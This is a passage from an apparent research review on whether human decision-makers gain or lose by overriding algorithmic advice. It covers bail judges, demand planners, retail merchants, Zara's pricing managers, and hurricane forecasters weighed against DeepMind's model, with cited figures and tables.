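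Among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white release rates than the algorithm would have produced. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have given up accuracy for fairness. Accuracy and fairness may still have conflicted for some individual judges.

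Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. If judges did badly only because they favoured some groups, such as younger defendants, they should do about as well as the algorithm when all the defendants are young. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain most of the loss, but they can't rule out aims that vary within the groups, such as sparing parents or people with jobs. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges did pursue such aims, the extra misconduct would still be real but would not show that the judges had predicted badly. Greater trust in the score would then do little to change their decisions.

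### Following detention advice before elections

Judges sometimes follow the algorithm more closely for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little. The researchers conclude that public scrutiny, at least in this form, doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

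This may still be consistent with the finding that overrides do harm. The 62 judges in the study released about nine of every 100 defendants against the algorithm's advice, and roughly 29% of these defendants committed misconduct (calculated from the published gap between high-risk and low-risk defendants). Detaining half of those nine would have prevented about 1.2 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, but would also have jailed about three people who would not have committed any. The misconduct rate among released defendants would have fallen only from 15.9% to about 15.2%, which would be hard to detect in the short period before an election.

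Before an election, judges follow the algorithm more often when it recommends detention. This does not reduce the overrides that keep low-risk defendants in jail, which made up more than half of all overrides in the earlier study. If judges followed advice to release as well as advice to detain more closely, they could detain dangerous people without increasing the jail population.

### Kentucky's scores and recommendations

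Evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges may depart from a risk score because they fear blame, even if they don't doubt its accuracy. In early 2011, judges there saw whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, but got no recommendation. McKay reports that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, and that judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of these. The judges weren't overriding the score in the other 68%, because they still had to decide how much risk to accept.

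In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the change, found that judges set bail quite differently afterwards. But the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits.

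Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. After the law, the recommendation covered defendants with 13 points but not those with 14, although their risk was nearly the same. Albright compared cases on either side of that cutoff before and after the law, and found that judges granted bail without money about 40% more often just below it. Some of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to consider it. But judges already seemed to be using it in about 80% of cases, so she attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself.

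Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors such as past convictions or missed court dates. A "low risk" label gave judges almost no new information about them, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. She suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge, who can point out that the legislature advised the release if the defendant then commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

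In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. The rise in lenient bail also doesn't show that judges had been making mistakes, since a more lenient decision isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

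A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that overriding a risk score may have helped. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from the experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). It used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history and current charges. A formula turned the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without a deposit). The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the assessment, but calculated the recommendation for every case.

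| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, advice was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, advice was signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge saw the advice, 75.5% of decisions matched it, but about 70% would have matched anyway. The advice therefore changed few decisions. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's broader conclusion that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

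To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, and random assignment helped. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then commits misconduct, and cash bail for someone who would not have done so. They can count only the first kind directly. But because chance divided the cases, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit misconduct on a signature bond. If fewer of these people got a signature bond in one group, more of them must have got cash bail. The error rate in each group is therefore

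errors = share given cash bail + 2 × share given a signature bond who commit misconduct − share who would commit misconduct if given one

The last term is unknown, but it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They found that showing judges the advice did not significantly change the error rate.

The researchers also compared the judges with the algorithm alone. This comparison gives only a range of possible results, because no defendant's bail depended on the algorithm alone. Even so, for both missed court dates and new violent crime, the algorithm made significantly more errors than the judges did, whether or not the judges had its advice. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Decisions by a large language model were also worse than the judges'.

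This result seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding because the two studies made different comparisons. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judges imposed it in about 25%. When both kinds of error count equally, an extra cash bail reduces total errors only if the defendant is more likely than not to commit misconduct. Few defendants are that risky, so a stricter rule will usually make more errors even if it ranks defendants well by risk. Angelova and colleagues' comparison in the mid-Atlantic city held the release rate fixed and tested only the ranking.

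The Dane County judges may therefore have been right to reject much of the advice as too strict, even if the score ranked defendants better than they did. Researchers could test this directly by raising the algorithm's threshold until it recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants, the same share as the judges, and then comparing its errors with theirs.

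## Demand planners and retail managers who adjust model forecasts

Sales forecasting largely avoids the selective labels problem that complicates research on bail. A company soon finds out how many bottles of shampoo it sold, and researchers can score both the planner's forecast and the model's against that number.

### From the system's number to the planner's

A company needs a sales forecast for each product, often hundreds in all, to decide how much to make or order. If the forecast is too high, the company has unsold stock, and if it is too low, shelves are empty. Software produces the first forecast, usually from the product's past sales alone. One common method, exponential smoothing, moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales. If the forecast was 1,000 bottles, the company sold 1,100 and the smoothing weight is 0.2, the next forecast is 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 1,020.

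This calculation does not account for a half-price offer planned for next month. Planners therefore review the system's forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones they think are wrong.

Forecast value added is the change in a forecast's accuracy when a person adjusts the model's figure. Companies use it to find which forecasting steps waste effort, according to Doherty (2024). In an invented example, the system forecasts sales of 1,000 bottles, and a planner who has heard about a promotion raises the forecast to 1,300. The table shows three possible results, with each error as a percentage of actual sales.

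| Actual sales | System's error | Planner's error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 20.0% | 4.0% | +16.0 points |
| 1,100 | 9.1% | 18.2% | −9.1 points |
| 950 | 5.3% | 36.8% | −31.6 points |

In the second row, the planner was right that sales would beat the system's forecast, but the adjustment made the forecast less accurate. The forecast was 100 bottles too low, and the planner added 300, which left it 200 too high. An adjustment in the right direction improves accuracy only if it is less than twice the size needed, and one in the wrong direction always reduces accuracy.

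### More than 60,000 forecasts in four companies

In the best-known study of these adjustments, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the matching sales from four companies based in Britain: a maker of medicines, a food maker, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, adjustments increased accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it.

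Fildes and Goodwin (2007) say in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average. That is roughly the rate at the three manufacturers, which adjusted between 61% and 92%. The retailer adjusted only about a tenth of its forecasts but supplied most of the data, so planners changed 19% of all the forecasts in the study.

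*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, gives the errors for upward and downward adjustments separately, though the figures in the final version may differ slightly. The mean errors leave out the most extreme cases.

| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
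| Forecasts adjusted | 4,013 | 3,392 | 3,049 | 2,409 |
| Mean error, system | 29.1% | 46.9% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Mean error, planner | 39.6% | 26.6% | 64.9% | 28.5% |
| Median error, system | 20.2% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median error, planner | 17.6% | 15.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Adjusted in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% | 50.6% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' planners cut the mean error by about 20 percentage points when they lowered a forecast, but increased it by about 10 points when they raised one. The net effect across all their adjustments was the average improvement of 3.6 points that Fildes and Goodwin report.

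Fildes and Goodwin also say that banning upward adjustments would have increased the manufacturers' improvement from 3.6 points to more than 20. This overstates the benefit, because the 20 points is an average over only the lowered forecasts, while the 3.6 is an average over all adjusted forecasts. Averaged over all adjusted forecasts, the improvement under a ban would have been about 9 points.

The median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% with the manufacturers' upward adjustments. A typical upward adjustment did no harm, but a minority were badly wrong and pulled up the mean. Upward adjustments in the wrong direction added 44 points to the error on average, compared with 11 points for downward adjustments in the wrong direction.

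Part of the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts comes from the way the researchers measured error. If the forecast is 300 and sales are 100, the error is 200%, but if the forecast is 100 and sales are 300, it is 67%. A forecast that is too low can't be more than 100% wrong, so excessive optimism raises the mean error more than excessive caution. Stock-outs may also make downward adjustments look more accurate than they are. If a planner cuts a forecast to 800 and the company makes only 800, it can't sell more than that, so the forecast will look perfect even if customers wanted 1,000.

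Neither problem explains the difference at the retailer, where planners got the direction wrong for half of the forecasts they raised and a fifth of those they lowered. The difference among the manufacturers was smaller, 34% of raised forecasts against 28% of lowered ones. Fildes and Goodwin attributed it to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

### Large and small adjustments

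Fildes and colleagues measured each adjustment as a percentage of the system's forecast and split the adjustments at the median to compare larger and smaller ones. The table shows how often planners changed the forecast in the right direction.

| | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
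| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

The manufacturers' small upward adjustments were in the right direction barely more than half the time. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only with good evidence, because it takes nerve to make a change that senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They may make small changes to hedge against an uncertain rumour, or just to show that they have done their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts for products that come up early, and accept the later ones as they get tired.

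Another possible reason is that planners make large changes when the system's forecast is obviously wrong, so they would usually get the direction right without any special knowledge of the market.

In their 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues simulated a ban on small adjustments by replacing the smaller half of the adjustments with the system's forecasts. This did little to improve the forecasts that planners had raised and increased the mean error for those they had lowered, because many small cuts were in the right direction. The stronger argument against small adjustments is the time they take. The medicine maker held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of its managers' time.

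### A stock target and a weak system

The retailer's planners did far worse than the others partly because they weren't always trying to forecast sales. They often estimated the most that customers were likely to buy, so that the shops wouldn't run out. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 500 units to 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. If customers then buy 500, the planner's "error" is 10%, although holding 50 spare units may have been sensible.

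The measured loss may then reflect a different goal, as it may with bail judges who have aims other than preventing misconduct. But the planners still called the adjusted numbers forecasts, so colleagues could mistake them for expected sales. The retailer also hadn't worked out how much spare stock was worth holding, or checked whether the adjustments left it with too much.

The system's forecasts were also poor. For products whose forecasts the retailer's planners lowered, the system's mean error was 40.9%. The planners' changes cut it to 28.5%, but the simplest possible forecast, that sales will match the previous week's, had a mean error of 24.5%.

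The manufacturers' planners had more skill than that. When they lowered a forecast, their mean error was 26.6%, while copying the last month's sales would have given 41.4%. But some of their success probably came from correcting bad forecasts. None of the companies had tuned its software properly, and some fitted their models to only six months of sales because managers thought older data were irrelevant. With a better system, the planners would have had fewer mistakes to correct, and their adjustments might have done more harm than good.

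### Whether the adjustments contained useful information

An adjustment can make a forecast worse and still contain useful information if the planner correctly expects sales to rise but overestimates the increase. To test for this, Fildes and colleagues fitted an equation to roughly the first 80% of each company's data. The equation predicted sales from the system's forecast and the planner's adjustment, giving each the weight that would have worked best over that period. They then used those weights to forecast the remaining months or weeks. The table shows the mean errors for that later period.

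| | System | Planner | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, reweighting hardly helped, because their cuts were already about the right size. When they raised one, reweighting reversed the loss of accuracy but was no better on average than the system's original forecast, although it reduced the median error from 21.0% to 18.9%.

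At the retailer, reweighting produced more accurate forecasts than either the system or the planners, so the upward adjustments seem to have contained some information even though they were much too large. But the equation also corrects for faults in the system's forecasts, so part of the improvement may not be due to the planners.

### Promotions and noise

Planners at every company except the medicine maker named promotions as the main reason for their adjustments. A promotion is a good example of private information, because the planner knows that a supermarket will put a shampoo on offer in June, and software that uses only past sales can't predict the jump in sales. Planners also used news of price changes, stock levels and the weather.

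Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random movements. In one experiment, they kept doing this even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. When people had reliable news of an event such as a promotion, their adjustments usually helped, unless random variation in sales obscured the event's effect.

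Suppose a shampoo sells about 1,000 bottles a month, with random swings of 100 either way, and sells 1,100 in May. A planner who decides that the brand is catching on may raise the June forecast to 1,150. If underlying demand hasn't changed, June sales will probably be near 1,000 again. The planner can always find a story to explain May's sales, such as a rival's price rise or hot weather. Fildes and Goodwin describe forecasters who said that customers had bought early one year to beat a price increase, then gave a different reason why customers hadn't done so before the previous increase.

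A planner who had the right information but the wrong date would also seem to have reacted to noise. If a promotion started a month late, for example, the upward adjustment would be wrong in the first month, but a similar one should be right in the next. Fildes and colleagues checked this at the manufacturers. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of the following month's adjustments were also wrong (43% for upward adjustments). Bad timing therefore explains few of the mistakes.

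The companies could have learned more by recording the reason for each adjustment and checking later which reasons had led to better forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the US, 69% said their companies kept such records. None of the four companies kept them effectively, and their planners couldn't explain past adjustments from their own notes.

### Products helped and products harmed

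A larger analysis is less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) used a consistent method to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones.

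Just over half is a poor result, because planners who nudged every forecast slightly up or down at random would improve accuracy for about half of the products. But a count of products doesn't show how much accuracy changed on each one. If planners reduced the error by 15 points on 52% of products and increased it by 5 points on the other 48%, the average error would fall by about 5 points. The manufacturers' planners improved their average in a similar way, with large gains on the forecasts they lowered.

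Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a conference talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) say that a large error in the previous forecast may be one prompt for an adjustment. A large error may mean that the market has changed, but it may also be random, and a planner who reacts to every one will often make the next forecast worse.

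Companies can still let planners adjust forecasts. The 2025 analysis found that correcting the adjusted forecasts for planners' bias made them more accurate. The correction keeps whatever the planners know about a promotion and removes some of their usual optimism.

### Merchants who could override a tool

A more accurate forecast doesn't always make a company more money. A 20% error costs little on a product that keeps for years and a lot on one that spoils in a week. Researchers can measure the cost of overrides directly if a company agrees to compare profits with and without them. A shop may agree to this more readily than a hospital or court, since it risks only some profit.

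In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how letting merchants override an automated decision tool affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines gains and losses. Merchants' overrides increased profits on products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and reduced them on mature and declining products. Kesavan and Kushwaha note that firms allow overrides because managers may have private information, which would probably be most useful for newer products. For example, a part for a recent car model has a short sales history, but a merchant may know that many of those cars will soon need repairs. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the tool already has most of the useful evidence.

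The 5.77% loss is net of the gain on growth products, so the loss on mature and declining products must have been larger. If, hypothetically, growth products earned a fifth of the profit and overrides raised that profit by 4%, overrides would have to cut the profit on everything else by about 8% to produce the overall loss. A company in that position could keep the gain and avoid the loss by allowing overrides only on growth products.

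A retailer could easily apply such a rule because it knows roughly which stage each product has reached. The court in the mid-Atlantic city had no way to tell in advance which overrides would help. But the retail result comes from one company and one tool, and the profit at stake elsewhere would depend on how good the tool there was.

### Price recommendations at Zara

The fashion chain Zara had evidence that its pricing system increased revenue, but its managers rejected many of the system's recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how each country's manager set prices in clearance sales, which usually last 10 to 12 weeks. Each week the manager decided how much to cut prices in each category of clothes. Prices could fall during the sale but not rise.

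Before Zara had a clearance pricing system, managers usually cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer decisions to make. The system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it increased clearance revenue by 5.8%.

The price that sells all the stock may not be the one that earns the most revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price earns €3,500 and the lower one €3,000. A manager who dislikes having 30 unsold coats will choose the lower price and lose €500 in revenue.

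In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of the system's price recommendations, and those in franchise countries followed 46.4%. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from a recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell out.

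The managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so they had no obvious reason to prefer lower prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think that managers held on to their old rule, and that the screen reinforced this habit by displaying stock and sales more prominently than revenue. They acknowledge that field data can't prove this explanation. They also didn't measure what each override cost, and some managers may have had good reasons, such as a local holiday that the system had missed.

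Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. From summer 2011, it showed managers how much revenue they had earned so far, as a share of what the original stock would have earned at full price. This did not clearly change how often they followed the recommendations. From summer 2012, it also showed the figure for the same week a year earlier, so that managers could tell whether they were doing well. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara owned the shops.

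The 9.5-point estimate doesn't come from a randomised trial. Both groups saw the new screens at the same time, and managers in the comparison group had helped to design them. If the changes also increased adherence in that group, the estimate is too low. It could be too high if franchise managers were catching up anyway as they got used to the system, although the researchers adjusted for the number of sales in which each manager had used it.

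Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the recommendations least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed them most. Some of this pattern is probably due to chance, since people with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

Zara's measure of revenue was higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca disguised the exact values for confidentiality, so the size of the increase isn't public. The increase can't be credited to greater adherence alone, because the clothes, the economy and the number of countries also changed over those three years.

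If the pilot's 5.8% gain came from following every recommendation, and each recommendation contributed equally, a 9.5-point increase in adherence would be worth roughly 0.6% of clearance revenue. The true figure would be higher if managers had been rejecting the most valuable recommendations, and lower if many of the prices they newly accepted were close to what they would have chosen anyway.

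## Weather and world-event forecasters compared with models

Hurricane forecasters find out within days how accurate they were. As with sales forecasts, researchers can score forecasters and models on the same cases. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes its own forecast errors beside those of the models its forecasters use.

### How the Hurricane Center scores its forecasts

Every six hours during a tropical storm, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight points from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Its forecasters start from the output of a dozen or more models. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while newer AI models apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. Consensus models combine several others, either as a simple average or with weights that correct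 for past errors.

After the season, NHC reconstructs each storm's path and measures how far away each forecast was. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, also convert the errors into a skill score:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. For Atlantic storms in 2025, its average error two days ahead was 191 nautical miles (354 km). The National Hurricane Center's (NHC's) average error was 49.2 nautical miles (91 km), which is 74% smaller and so gives a skill of 74%.

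To keep the comparison fair, NHC scores every model on the same set of forecasts, so no model gains by missing the difficult ones. It also scores only model output that forecasters could have seen in time. The US government's GFS model, for example, finishes about an hour after NHC publishes its forecast, so NHC scores the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

The records don't show what a forecaster would have predicted without a particular model. The models also disagree with one another, so a forecaster has to depart from most of them. If a forecaster's error is larger than the best model's, following that model would have been better, but the forecaster may still have given it a lot of weight.

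### Official forecasts before 2025

In 2024, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than every individual model at all eight lead times. The table gives average errors in nautical miles from Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*. The average of several runs of one model counts as an individual model.

| Atlantic, 2024 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
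|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 27.8 | 45.0 | 67.3 | 115.3 |
| Best single model | 30.8 | 50.1 | 76.3 | 152.8 |
| Simple average of models | 27.7 | 46.4 | 68.4 | 140.2 |
| Corrected consensus | 26.9 | 45.0 | 68.7 | 136.2 |

The consensus models were much harder to beat. The simple average was slightly better than the official forecast at 12 and 24 hours, and the corrected consensus was better up to 36 hours. The forecasters had a clear advantage only at four and five days.

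That advantage was unusual. Over 2022–24, the official Atlantic forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus models. In the eastern Pacific in 2024, one consensus model beat the official forecast, and GFS also beat it slightly at three and four days. Forecasters in these years lost little by using their own judgment, but they usually gained little over a good consensus model.

### DeepMind's first season

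In 2025 NHC's forecasters could also see an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind. Its track forecasts were more accurate than theirs at most lead times. The errors below are in nautical miles and come from Cangialosi and colleagues.

| 2025 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
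| Atlantic, simple average | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Eastern Pacific, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, simple average | 26.8 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 91.4 | 128.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. This fairly describes the skill scores, which differ by about five points at 72 hours, but DeepMind's error at that lead time was 15 nautical miles (28 km), or 18%, smaller. The gap in skill scores looks small because both forecasts were much better than the baseline.

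The five-day results are less certain because they are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these are successive forecasts for the same storm, which tend to have similar errors.

The forecasters don't seem to have ignored DeepMind. In 2025, the official three-day forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error 17 nautical miles smaller than that of a simple average of models that excluded DeepMind. DeepMind's error was 32 miles smaller, so NHC achieved just over half the improvement it would have made by using DeepMind's forecasts instead of the average. In 2024, NHC had beaten the average by only about one mile at that lead time. The forecasters may have leaned towards DeepMind in 2025, or they may have recognised that some older models were doing badly.

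Forecasters also had good reasons not to copy the DeepMind model's forecasts. The model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which the comparison leaves out. Forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive in time. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes the season as a time of experimentation, when forecasters were still building trust in the new tools.

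Part of the measured loss from not following DeepMind comes from choosing the best model after the season. Nobody could have known in advance that DeepMind would do so well, and a model's success in one season does not reliably predict success in the next. In 2024 GFS was among the best single models at five days, with an average Atlantic error of 158 nautical miles. In 2025 its error was 362 nautical miles, the worst of the models compared. A forecaster who had copied GFS in 2025 because of its 2024 record would have had more than twice NHC's error.

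Hogsett also says that verification over many storms shows that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That was true of Atlantic tracks in 2024, but not of tracks in either ocean in 2025.

### Where forecasters still added accuracy

DeepMind had less of an advantage in predicting wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025, it was slightly better than NHC at 36 to 60 hours and no better at the other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, NHC was better at every lead time, with an average error of 10.5 knots three days ahead, compared with DeepMind's 12.9. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) had reported from preliminary figures that DeepMind was the best model for both track and intensity in both oceans, but the final figures don't support this for eastern Pacific intensity.

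Forecasters also did better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. These cases are among the most dangerous, because a weak storm can become a major hurricane shortly before it reaches land. Over 2023–25, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) correctly predicted a larger share of them than the models it was compared with, and it scored better on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Forecasters' advantage on intensity predates AI models. In its report on 2021, the NHC found that its Atlantic intensity forecasts had beaten every model at 12 to 36 hours and at 72 hours.

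A model can deserve much more trust for one quantity than for another. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European Centre's AI model had lower track errors than the National Hurricane Center in 2025 but showed basically no skill at predicting intensity. A forecaster who relied on it more for both would have improved the track forecast but made the intensity forecast worse.

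### The 2026 season

DeepMind's hurricane model led in 2025 and again in 2026, so its first lead was probably not just luck. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and it beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it was only about as accurate as NHC, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than both.

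These figures are preliminary and come mostly from the Pacific. Commander (2026) reports in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* that the Atlantic had only 10 named storms all season, compared with 20 in the eastern Pacific. In 2025, DeepMind already had a 22% lead in five-day forecasts for the eastern Pacific but no lead in the Atlantic.

By 2026 the forecasters knew about DeepMind's record, so inexperience explains less of the gap. Some of the gap is deliberate, because models can swing from one run to the next and NHC gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

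Suppose a storm will come ashore 60 miles east of a city. A model's four successive forecasts put the landfall 20, 90, 40 and 70 miles east, for an average error of 25 miles. The official forecasts put it 20, 30, 35 and 45 miles east, for an average error of 27.5 miles. The model is more accurate, but its forecast moves by 30 to 70 miles with each update. An official deciding which towns to evacuate might reasonably prefer the official forecast, which never moves by more than 10 miles.

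Local 10 describes the forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's average track error was substantially lower than NHC's, but its forecasts jumped around while NHC's shifted gradually east. Franklin thought that NHC had settled on the correct track sooner. An analyst who looked only at average error would conclude that NHC lost accuracy by departing from DeepMind's forecasts.

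Nobody has separated the accuracy that NHC gives up to keep its forecasts consistent from the accuracy it loses by underusing DeepMind's forecasts. One way would be to smooth DeepMind's forecasts until they were as steady as NHC's, then compare the errors.

### Whether the difference has harmed anyone

The verification reports measure forecast errors in distance and wind speed. They don't trace any deaths, injuries or damage to the gap between NHC and DeepMind, which would require knowing who would have evacuated or stayed under a different forecast.

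The average gap is also small by the time warnings go out. NHC issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds should arrive. At that lead time in the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average error was 7 nautical miles (13 km) smaller than NHC's. NHC's forecast cone allows for much larger errors. Its 36-hour circle for 2026 has a radius of 49 nautical miles, set so that two-thirds of recent errors fall within it.

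In the most destructive case with published figures, Hurricane Melissa, DeepMind's forecasts were comparable to NHC's or slightly better. Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. NHC's forecast four days before landfall had a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to a presentation by NOAA, its parent agency. A larger difference between the forecasts could still matter in another storm, particularly four or five days ahead, when some places have to begin planning evacuations.

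### Tetlock's experts and simple extrapolation

Forecasters of political and economic events have a much weaker record against models. The best-known evidence is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically assigned probabilities to three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

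On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue did better, and formal statistical models did better still. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory, but less accurate than the statistical models.

The experts had not seen the rules' predictions when they made their own, so none of their errors were overrides.

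### Experiments that showed forecasters a model

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, funded by a US intelligence research agency, showed people machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports results from one system in the competition, with 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who could see the machine forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only historical data. Adding the machine forecasts directly to the group's combined forecast also improved accuracy, and this did not require persuading any individual to trust them.

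In an earlier analysis of hybrid forecasting, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) estimated how much weight people gave the models. They used forecasts made without a model to estimate what people would have believed on their own. They found that people rarely trusted the models and tended to choose ones that agreed with what they already thought. Only the best forecasters trusted the models when the models were likely to do well. This is direct evidence of underuse, and it suggests that raising everyone's trust equally would be a crude remedy.

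Language models can give advice in conversation, which makes their influence harder to measure. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. One version of the chatbot used the methods of skilled forecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). Both improved people's accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker chatbot that gave no numerical predictions.

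The deliberately flawed assistant also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from discussing the question rather than from following good advice. The comparison also depended heavily on one unusual question. Without that question, the better assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%.

### AI systems and skilled human forecasters

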